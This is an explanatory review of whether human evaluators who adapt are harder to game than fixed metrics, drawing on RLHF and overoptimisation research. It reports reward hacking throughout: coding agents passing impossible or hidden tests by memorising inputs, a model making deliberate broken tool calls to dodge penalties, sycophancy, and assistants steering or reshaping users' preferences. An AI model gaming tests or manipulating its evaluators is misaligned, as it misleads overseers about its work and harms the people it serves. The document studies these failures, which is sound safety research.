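# Whether adaptive human evaluators are harder to game than fixed metrics

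## Fixed metrics, adaptive evaluators and what gaming means

Developers train and judge AI systems by scores, which may come from a program that checks the system's output or from people who say which of two answers they prefer. Either kind of score stands in for something harder to measure, and a system can often raise its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. One open question is whether a score is harder to game when it comes from people, who can learn and change their minds, than when it comes from a rule written in advance.

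*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding assistants 30 programs to write, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel, with two sets of automated tests for each. The assistants could see the first set, which checked one feature at a time, and rerun it as they worked. The second set was hidden and tested the same features in combination, as real use would. In the database task, a visible test checks that the program can join two tables, and a hidden one joins two tables, groups the result and filters it. The hidden tests required nothing beyond the written specification. Every leading assistant scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. One supposed compiler was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

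Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model partly on feedback from everyday users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and ships a new version as often as every five hours. This training also produced exploits. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by deliberately making a broken call on a task it would probably fail, and training reinforced the habit. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

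In both cases, the weak point was the rule that Cursor used to turn users' reactions into numbers, and engineers repaired it. The problem does not seem to have been that users liked what they got. The live loop therefore contained a fixed metric. Jackson and colleagues think that gaming is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, because every point where parts of the production system connect is a possible exploit. They also think it is harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done are a stricter test than a benchmark. This is a company's view of its own product, and the two exploits it reports are ones it caught.

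### Terms

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that every metric is a proxy. For example, test scores stand in for good teaching, and arrests stand in for crime. Thomas and Uminsky connect this with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that monetary statistics stopped tracking inflation once central banks targeted them.

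Gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in what its designer wanted to measure. Thomas and Uminsky retell a case from the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in English emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency department, made patients wait in queued ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but 69% of patients surveyed said they were.

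The hospital managers presumably knew what they were doing, but the definition doesn't require gaming to be deliberate. In *SpecBench*, an assistant can fail the hidden tests because it wrote a lookup table, or because it built each feature in good faith and could not make them work together. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, and both are gaming in the sense used here because the visible score overstates the work. But only the lookup table is much evidence that training or search finds exploits. Zhao and colleagues also found larger failures in weaker models, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as an ability to find exploits.

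Optimisation pressure is how hard and how long training or search pushes a system to raise its score. Researchers can measure it by counting training steps or candidate answers. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a common alternative, the KL distance, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Enough pressure on an imperfect proxy leads to overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

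A fixed metric is a scoring rule that stays unchanged while a system trains against it. An adaptive evaluator is a person or group whose way of scoring changes with experience of the system. Either can involve people or software. Essay-grading software used in at least 22 US states rewards length and vocabulary, and Thomas and Uminsky report that computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words therefore scores well. A human examiner who had to follow the same rubric to the letter would also have to pass the gibberish, and would be a fixed metric. If the software's owners collected the gibberish every month and retrained the grader to reject it, the owners and grader together would be an adaptive evaluator.

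### How human feedback reaches a model

Most training on human judgement uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, more than a person can practically score, so they trained a second model to predict the person's scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the language-model version in three steps in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

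1. Collect comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. Train a reward model. This model gives each answer a number R, and training adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices. The usual assumption is that P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), so a lead of one point means that people pick A about 73% of the time.
3. Optimise against the reward model. The system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the system moves away from its starting point.

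*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors supplied the human judgements, and a reward model learned from their rankings on 33,000 prompts. The optimisation step then used the reward model on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues noted that reward-model training and optimisation could be repeated with new comparisons on the newest model, but most of their comparisons came from earlier models that had only learned to imitate demonstrations.

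So during optimisation, what people call human feedback is a frozen copy of past human judgements, which makes it a fixed metric by the definition above. It also becomes less reliable as training proceeds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the system's answers stop resembling the ones people judged, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Christiano and colleagues had already run into this problem. When they gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

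The remedy is to collect new judgements on the latest outputs and update the metric with them. Doing this after every update to the system is impractical because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, retraining the reward model so often takes too much computation, and new labels take time and money. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) distinguish offline RLHF, which gathers every judgement before optimisation starts, from periodic RLHF, which gathers more at intervals, and online RLHF, which adjusts the reward model and system together after each small batch. In their experiments, the periodic version collected 25,600 judgements between updates and the online version collected 64. They note that the benefit of periodic updating grows as the interval shrinks.

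The "people" in the experiments were simulated by a large reward model whose preferences never changed. Wolf and colleagues also used a simulated judge. Such experiments can measure the value of using a fresh copy of a constant evaluator, but they can't show what happens when evaluators learn, because none of these did.

Outside the laboratory, it is now unusual to collect preferences and train a reward model only once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems keep updating both the preference data and the reward models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that a typical interval between updates for early assistants was a week; Cursor's is about five hours. For a deployed system, it is therefore often more useful to ask how soon developers will update the reward model than whether the evaluator is a human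 or a metric.

### Three speeds of adaptation

Scoring also adapts when people revise their standards within a single sitting. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners graded a language model's outputs as good or bad, using a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade, but grading changed those criteria, and some went back and altered earlier grades. The paper calls this criteria drift. The sample was small and no system was training against the grades, so the study shows that standards can change quickly, but not that the changes protect against gaming.

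Other changes take weeks of use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition rated a chatbot as more competent and useful from session to session, and felt closer to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who talked with a flattering AI for three weeks were more inclined to ask an AI for advice, relative to friends and family, than people who talked with a neutral one. Rising ratings are ambiguous, because users may have learned how to get more out of the chatbot or may simply have grown fond of it.

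The third speed is that of training rounds, which may come every few hours or every week. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers mixed comparisons from their newest models into the existing data, then trained new reward models and new assistants on the mixture. What evaluators have learned affects the reward only after this retraining. A user who discovers that the assistant's cheerful "all tests pass" is worthless can protect herself immediately, but the reward model keeps rewarding the phrase until it is next retrained. If she has meanwhile grown to enjoy the cheerfulness, the new reward model learns that preference too.

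### Two hypotheses

The optimistic hypothesis is that people learn to see through what a system does to please them. A programmer who accepts a bad change and has to undo it will read the next one more closely, whereas a test suite that passes a lookup table will keep passing it. The most common test case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a person more than the facts warrant. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers labelled with human preferences. They found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The hypothesis concerns people who have to live with the answers they accept, so evidence from raters who compare two answers and move on doesn't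 test it directly, though it does look bad for human judges. For the hypothesis to hold, people must notice the flattery and then mark the answer down for it.

The pessimistic hypothesis is that when people change, they give a system a second thing to exploit. A system can exploit a fixed metric wherever the metric differs from what its designer wanted. An adaptive evaluator has similar gaps, but she also learns, and a system that interacts with her many times can influence how she learns.

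A system can game an adaptive evaluator in two ways. Steering exploits how the evaluator learns in order to get particular judgements, without changing her values. For example, a coding assistant might make thirty small, flawless changes in a row. Its user reasonably concludes that she can stop checking and approves the thirty-first change, which is broken, even though she still wants working code. Shaping changes what the evaluator values or counts as good. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely content.

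A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask what the evaluator would do if someone showed her all the facts. The programmer would withdraw her approval, but Alice would not, because she no longer holds the standard by which she would have objected. The line is blurrier than this test suggests. Drawing on psychology and economics, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly construct their preferences through interaction with other people, tools and institutions, and that preferences have layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. If so, some shaping is unavoidable, and some of it, such as most education, is welcome.

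Freezing the evaluator does not avoid the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe "reward lock-in", in which a system that optimises for a person's initial preferences may act to keep those preferences from changing. In their example, a therapy chatbot's reward model comes from a user who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the time. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

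The two hypotheses are compatible, because the same programmer may get better at spotting flattery and worse at checking code. Which effect is larger, and under what conditions, still has to be settled.

### Yardsticks

The basic measurement is the gap between score and true quality at a given optimisation pressure. Zhao and colleagues compute it as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones, so an assistant that passes 100% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 points. A metric that has held up through a thousand training steps can't be compared directly with a person who has held up through ten conversations, because they have been under different amounts of pressure. With human evaluators, the hard part is finding a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the evaluator's own verdict, such as an expert's check or whether the code still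 runs a month later.

The next consideration is the effort needed to find an exploit, measured in attempts or computation. People's slowness is an underrated advantage here, because it limits trial and error. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips, and longer outputs take longer to judge. RLHF gives up much of this protection at step three, because trial and error is much faster against a fixed model of a person's judgments than against the person.

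An exploit also has a lifetime, from when the scorer first rewards it until the scorer stops. Against a fixed metric, it lasts for the rest of the training run. Against a metric that someone refreshes, it lasts at least until the next refresh, and longer if the evaluators haven't noticed it. A five-hour cycle therefore doesn't guarantee a five-hour lifetime. Composer kept asking questions long enough to cause a visible fall in its rate of edits.

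All three measurements assume that "true quality" is fixed, so one also has to check whether the standard has changed. If it has, the gap can close without the assistant getting any better. Alice's assistant has a gap of zero by her final standard but a large gap by her original one. Measuring against both requires a record of what she wanted before the assistant began to influence her. Even with that record, someone must decide which standard counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding and found that each either left room for undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be very useful.

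## How optimisation exploits a fixed metric

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of what happens when an incomplete metric is optimised, and illustrates it with a company that runs a video site. The company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of what they watch and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the company builds a ranking system that maximises revenue plus engagement.

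In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. The metric covers only J of them. Some resource, such as users' attention, is limited, so the attributes can't all rise forever. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system changes the world step by step, in whatever way raises the score, until the score can rise no further.

If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the metric ends at its floor (Theorem 1). If diversity were still above its floor, the system could raise its score by giving up a little diversity and shifting the freed attention to revenue, so the process would not yet have settled. This result does not require the system to be hostile to diversity or to know that anyone values it.

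### A worked example

The four attributes are A (revenue), B (engagement), C (diversity) and D (well-being). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set U = A + B + C + D and limit resources by A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Because of the squares, each further point of an attribute uses more resources than the last. In this example, every attribute has a floor of 0, the metric is A + B, and the site starts out strong on diversity and well-being but earns little.

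| State (A, B, C, D) | Metric, A + B | Utility, U |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the metric is a good guide, because raising revenue and engagement requires little sacrifice while they are low. Utility peaks at 20. After that the system loses more than it gains, and gaining the final 0.14 points on the metric lowers utility by almost 2 points. The score rises at every step, so nobody could tell from the score alone when the company should have stopped.

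The loss here is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Lowering that limit would make no difference in this example, because the values are squared and negative ones use up resources too. Theorem 2 covers worlds where giving up an attribute always frees something for the others. Under the theorem, if two conditions hold, optimising any fixed incomplete metric ends with utility below any level you name.

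1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded) for every u.
2. At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

A two-attribute example shows what each condition does. Let X + Y ≤ 10 and U = √X + Y, so that X has diminishing returns, and let the metric be X alone. Starting from X = 1 and Y = 9, where U is 10, the system keeps converting Y into X. If the floor on Y is −90, it stops at X = 100, and U is −80. If the floor is −9,990, U ends at −9,890. Only the floor limits the loss. Now replace √X with X in the utility function. The system can still drive Y down just as far, but each unit of Y lost adds a unit of X of equal value. This version violates the first condition because U stays at 10 and never falls.

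The theorem holds whichever optimisation method the system uses and whichever attributes the designer picked. It requires the metric to stay fixed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating it during optimisation can avoid the loss. It also requires every attribute to compete with every other for resources. Real attributes sometimes support each other. For example, a site that made its users miserable would eventually lose some of them, and revenue with them. Such links would give attributes missing from the metric some protection that the model leaves out.

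Something close to Theorem 1 occurs in practice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that an answer should meet. Three leading AI models compared its answers with those of the model before training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. The rubric left out qualities such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. The trained model did meet more of the listed criteria, so grading more carefully against the same list would not have solved the problem.

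### Metrics that leave nothing out

Neither theorem applies to a metric that covers everything of value, and a proof checker comes close to being such a metric when the statement to be proved is precise. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which uses a similar model, gives a condition under which some metrics that depend on every attribute still lead to catastrophe.

Optimisation can exploit even small errors in a metric's weights. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states: a waiting state worth nothing, a chore worth −1 point per step, and a goal worth 20 points that the agent can reach only through the chore. After reaching the goal, the agent goes back to waiting, say for 100 steps on average. Suppose the metric awards 1 point per step for the chore because the chore is useful. An agent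 that keeps returning to the goal scores 21 points every 102 steps, or about 0.2 per step. An agent that does the chore forever scores 1 per step, so optimisation selects endless chores. Their true value is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Human feedback can easily introduce this error. People choose things partly for their consequences, but developers usually train reward models as if each choice showed what is good in itself. A developer can therefore learn a badly wrong metric from raters who judged sensibly.

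How much harm an error does also depends on which answers it affects. Optimisation is like picking the highest-scoring answer from an ever larger pile. A high score can come from high quality or from a large error in the answer's favour, and if extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, the top scores will come mostly from errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three outcomes. In the benign case, quality has the heavier tail (extreme values are more common) and optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier, the score first stops carrying information about quality (the weak form of Goodhart's law), and then further optimisation lowers quality (the strong form). *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tests the effect of an error's location more directly, by calculating what happens when a metric reverses the order of the best answers or of the worst. Reversing the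 best did little damage under light optimisation but ruined the result under heavy optimisation. A metric that ranked the best answers correctly was enough to guide training. A metric's average accuracy can therefore be misleading, since heavy optimisation produces mostly answers from the top of the range.

### How quality rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this effect. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

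They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a system writes n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL distance from the original system. For best-of-n this distance has an exact formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 6. The gold score R followed these curves:

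- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

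Pushing best-of-n far past the point where quality peaks takes a very large number of candidates. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, quality peaks at around 1,400 candidates, but erasing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the system that the last step produced, and the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

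Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward model learned almost nothing. Increasing the size of the system under training from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the gap between the two scores, though Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also warned that their curves might not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the metric.

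The rise and fall in quality also indicates what kind of error causes it. Well-behaved random noise would make the reward model overstate improvements, but quality would still rise with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses similar reasoning to detect gaming. A judge who is always too generous raises every score by the same amount, which can't make one judge's scores fall while another's rise.

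### What later work changed

Later work has found the same pattern under other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too, although another simple curve fits about as well. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that overoptimisation persists across reinforcement learning, direct training and selection among finished answers. Methods without an explicit reward model still optimise a proxy, because the comparisons they train on are a limited sample of what people want.

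Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much additional data helps, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K). They derived this from a simplified model, then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the predicted dependence on M explained 97–99% of the variation in peak quality, though log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

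Collecting more of the same data is therefore a slow way to fix a metric. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The useful KL budget grows with log M, so doubling that budget means roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues gathered their comparisons in advance from an unchanging gold model, and they selected among ready-made answers instead of training a system. The rule still needs to be tested with real people and real training.

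Quality can also level off rather than fall. In Wang, Du and colleagues' *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), it did so while the reward model's score kept rising, and between 41% and 66% of the gain in score reflected no gain in quality. The researchers compared two equally accurate reward models, neither of which checked facts. One favoured confident detail, and in 97–100% of tests, systems trained on it invented details about things that don't exist. The other favoured displays of diligence, and its systems deflected factual questions in 67–98% of tests. Equally accurate metrics can therefore produce opposite faults, but these faults could be predicted from what each reward model favoured.

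### Coding agents that pass the tests

Automated tests are the most common fixed metric in programming, and researchers have measured how often coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) game them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification and told agents to follow the specification. An agent that did so would fail the tests, so any pass was a sure sign of gaming. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of one set of these impossible tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming puzzles.

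More recent models still do this, at very different rates. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave impossible puzzles to three Anthropic models in November 2026. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Opus is the largest of the three and Haiku the smallest, so the rate did not simply rise or fall with ability.

Tests on impossible tasks probably overstate how often agents game ordinary work, because they leave the agent no honest way to succeed. But gaming is also common on tasks that agents can solve. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Rogero (2026) collects further cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. In one, Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts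 by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of software problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

At these rates, a score can lose most of its meaning. METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered neither figure reliable.

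Larger tasks leave more room for gaming. In the *SpecBench* experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Their explanation, which resembles the model of missing attributes, is that the number of possible interactions between parts of a program grows much faster than the number of tests of single features. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, since some small programs involve difficult interactions and some large ones divide neatly into separate parts. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

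Asking an agent not to game the metric helps in some cases. Zhong and colleagues report that a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's gaming rate on one set of impossible puzzles from 92% to 1%. But Rogero reproduces a METR test in which a model gamed the task in 80% of attempts under the original instructions and in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer would have intended. These rates come from different tasks, prompts and definitions of gaming, so they don't establish a trend.

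### What a fixed metric has in its favour

A test suite applies the same checks to every answer, so flattery and persistence don't affect it. A reward model has less of this advantage, because it inherits any bias towards flattery that its raters had. Designers can also introduce biases by accident. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality and found that it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT came to mention them excessively. Still, the system being optimised can't introduce new weaknesses into a frozen reward model.

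Developers can also audit a fixed metric. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes how it looked for suspiciously high scores and inspected those runs by hand. Where it found gaming, it read every run on that type of task and found many more attempts, most of which had failed and so had not shown up in the scores. Another kind of audit uses impossible tasks, which work because the designer knows in advance what an honest answer must score. Such tests are hard to design when the evaluator is a person whose standards change.

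The best audit depends on the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used short programming problems and found that an AI judge reading the code caught clear cases of gaming very well, while hidden tests added little. In *SpecBench*, the hidden tests caught most of the gaming, probably because the programs were large enough to fail in ways that can't be seen in any single piece of code. Zhong and colleagues found that a more drastic measure, hiding all the tests from the agent, cut successful gaming almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary problems.

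Finally, failures of a fixed metric are reproducible. An engineer who finds an exploit can run it again and check that a repair works. Gao and colleagues could predict a decline in quality only because the metric did not change while they measured it. Reproducibility also makes exploits easier for a system to learn, because an exploit that works once will work every time and training will reliably reinforce it. Audits with fixed rules have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found preliminary evidence that systems learn to stay just below the threshold that would trigger an audit.

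A developer could in principle keep the early gains and avoid the later losses by stopping in time. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a theoretical case for this kind of restraint. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes does far worse than one acting at random, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. With the right limits on its capability, an agent produces something valuable from the same flawed goal. But choosing the limit, or when to stop, requires judging true quality separately from the score. For most of what people ask of AI systems, people have to make that judgement by looking at the latest results.

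## How revising the metric closes exploits

A person who looks at the latest results can change what the system optimises as well as stop it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this option to their model, in which optimising a fixed, incomplete metric eventually does harm. At regular intervals, the person inspects the state of the world and then keeps the metric, replaces it or switches the system off. Each replacement is as incomplete as the original, but she can choose different attributes for it to include.

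Checks alone don't guarantee a good outcome. A wasteful enough system could destroy much of the community's well-being for slightly more revenue before the first check. The safest choice with such a system is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" system, which doesn't destroy resources. Formally, it never moves to a state if another feasible state would score at least as well, change no attribute by more, and change at least one by less. An efficient system will still cut diversity on the video site, but only to free resources for whatever the metric rewards.

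### Choosing what to measure next

The person now needs a rule for choosing attributes. The model ranks them by sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the current level of the attribute, U is utility and C is resource use. On the video site, an extra point of any attribute adds one point of utility. Resource use is the sum of the squares of the attribute levels, so an extra point of an attribute at level s uses about 2s units of resources. Sensitivity is therefore 1/(2s), and a unit of resources adds the most utility when it goes to the attribute with the lowest level.

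Theorem 3 covers a metric made up of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, scored exactly as the person values them. Near the system's current state, every efficient move that raises this score also raises utility, because it shifts resources from unmeasured attributes to measured ones, where they are worth more. The guarantee may not hold farther away, since sensitivities change as the system moves.

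Suppose the metric is revenue plus engagement (A + B), and the system raises each by one point an hour while lowering diversity (C) and well-being (D) equally.

| Hours | State (A, B, C, D) | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D | Utility, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 0.50 | 0.07 | 16 |
| 3 | (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) | 0.13 | 0.09 | 19.7 |
| 4 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20 |
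| 5 | (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 0.08 | 0.13 | 19.5 |
| 6.1 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 0.07 | unlimited | 14.1 |

A + B is the right metric until all four attributes reach 5. If the person checks after three hours, she finds U at 19.7 and has no reason to change anything. If she checks after five hours, she finds that the system has gone slightly too far and can bring it back by replacing the metric with C + D. If she first checks after seven hours, she finds U at 14.1, which is worse than where she started. In the model, she can still recover by switching to C + D, but a real site that had driven away its community might not get it back.

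Proposition 4 shows how frequent the checks must be. If the system moves at a speed of at most ε and the checks are δ apart, it can travel no further than εδ between them. Utility is sure to rise if that distance keeps the system within the region where Theorem 3 holds. A system that moves ten times faster therefore needs checks ten times as often.

The checks may also have to become more frequent as utility rises. From the starting state, the system can raise A and B by six points each before utility falls back to its initial level. From (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83), it can raise them by only 1.83 each. At (5, 5, 5, 5), utility is no more sensitive to one pair of attributes than to another, so the person should switch the system off.

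In this example she stops at the best possible state, but in general the process can stall before reaching it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process reaches the best state if the system can also leave every unmeasured attribute unchanged, but such a system would be hard to build.

The person in this model has considerable advantages over a real evaluator. She sees the true state at every check, knows what she values most in it, never changes her values, and can always replace the metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the system must not interfere with this replacement. They leave uncertain preferences and limited rationality to future work. If she mistakenly believed at the five-hour check that diversity and well-being were still at 7, she would keep A + B, and later checks would not help until she noticed.

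### Early experiments with fresh judgements

Refreshing a reward model works similarly, except that the model learns missing attributes from people's choices, so nobody has to name them. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the value of refreshing by removing one component of their method at a time. In these tests, a program that knew each task's true score supplied the comparisons, so the researchers could measure true performance exactly.

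The version that learned only from early comparisons, which produced the endless volleys in Pong, performed poorly. The main method kept collecting comparisons throughout training, but at a rate that roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. This gave the agent a reasonable metric early on and still allowed for later surprises. Human contractors followed the schedule only roughly. On most of the video games, their feedback worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. The researchers suspected that one reason was that contractors labelled in bursts, which concentrated the comparisons on a few stages of play.

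By 2022, Anthropic was updating the metric for its language assistants about once a week. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a frozen metric fails. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised an assistant against one while checking it with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for optimisation gave higher scores. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers, which only the latest assistants could supply. They also gave crowdworkers several versions of the assistant at once, because training makes an assistant's answers less varied.

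Refreshing the comparison data usually adds to it as well as updating it, so the team ran a test that kept the amount constant. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 older comparisons and another on the same number, drawn equally from the older data, from answers that an early reward model had selected, and from recent assistants. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as the quantity.

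But crowdworkers both supplied the training comparisons and judged the final results, so an answer that fooled them would have counted as an improvement. The test is good evidence that refreshing a reward model helps it keep predicting its raters' choices, but rather weak evidence that the raters could still judge the assistant's answers well as it improved. Their choices also became harder to predict as the assistants improved. The final reward model matched them 74% of the time on the oldest answers and 67% on the newest.

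The same project ran into an exploit that more data of the same kind would not have closed. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant into harmful behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two replies, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what makes a reply excellent. Some early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply instead of the worst.

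### Four rounds with an unchanging judge

Repeatedly refreshing the reward model was common in industry before anyone had systematically studied whether it stops overoptimisation or only delays it. Wolf and colleagues tested this with four full rounds of RLHF. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest system's answers to 1,000 prompts, then optimised a system against a new reward model for 6,000 steps. A simulated judge with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. The reward models had only 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the system had 410 million, which is tiny by current standards.

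Anyone who refreshes a metric has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared the main options.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to use | The latest round, all rounds, or a sample of constant size | All rounds worked best |
| Which reward model to use | The latest, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one with averaged weights | Little difference between the latest and the averages when the models were small |
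| Where to start the system | The original, the latest, or a blend of the last round's start and finish | The original was most reliable |

In the first round, quality collapsed once the KL distance passed about 200, and the judge's scores fell below zero. By the fourth round, systems restarted from the original kept positive scores even at large distances. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's shrank with each round.

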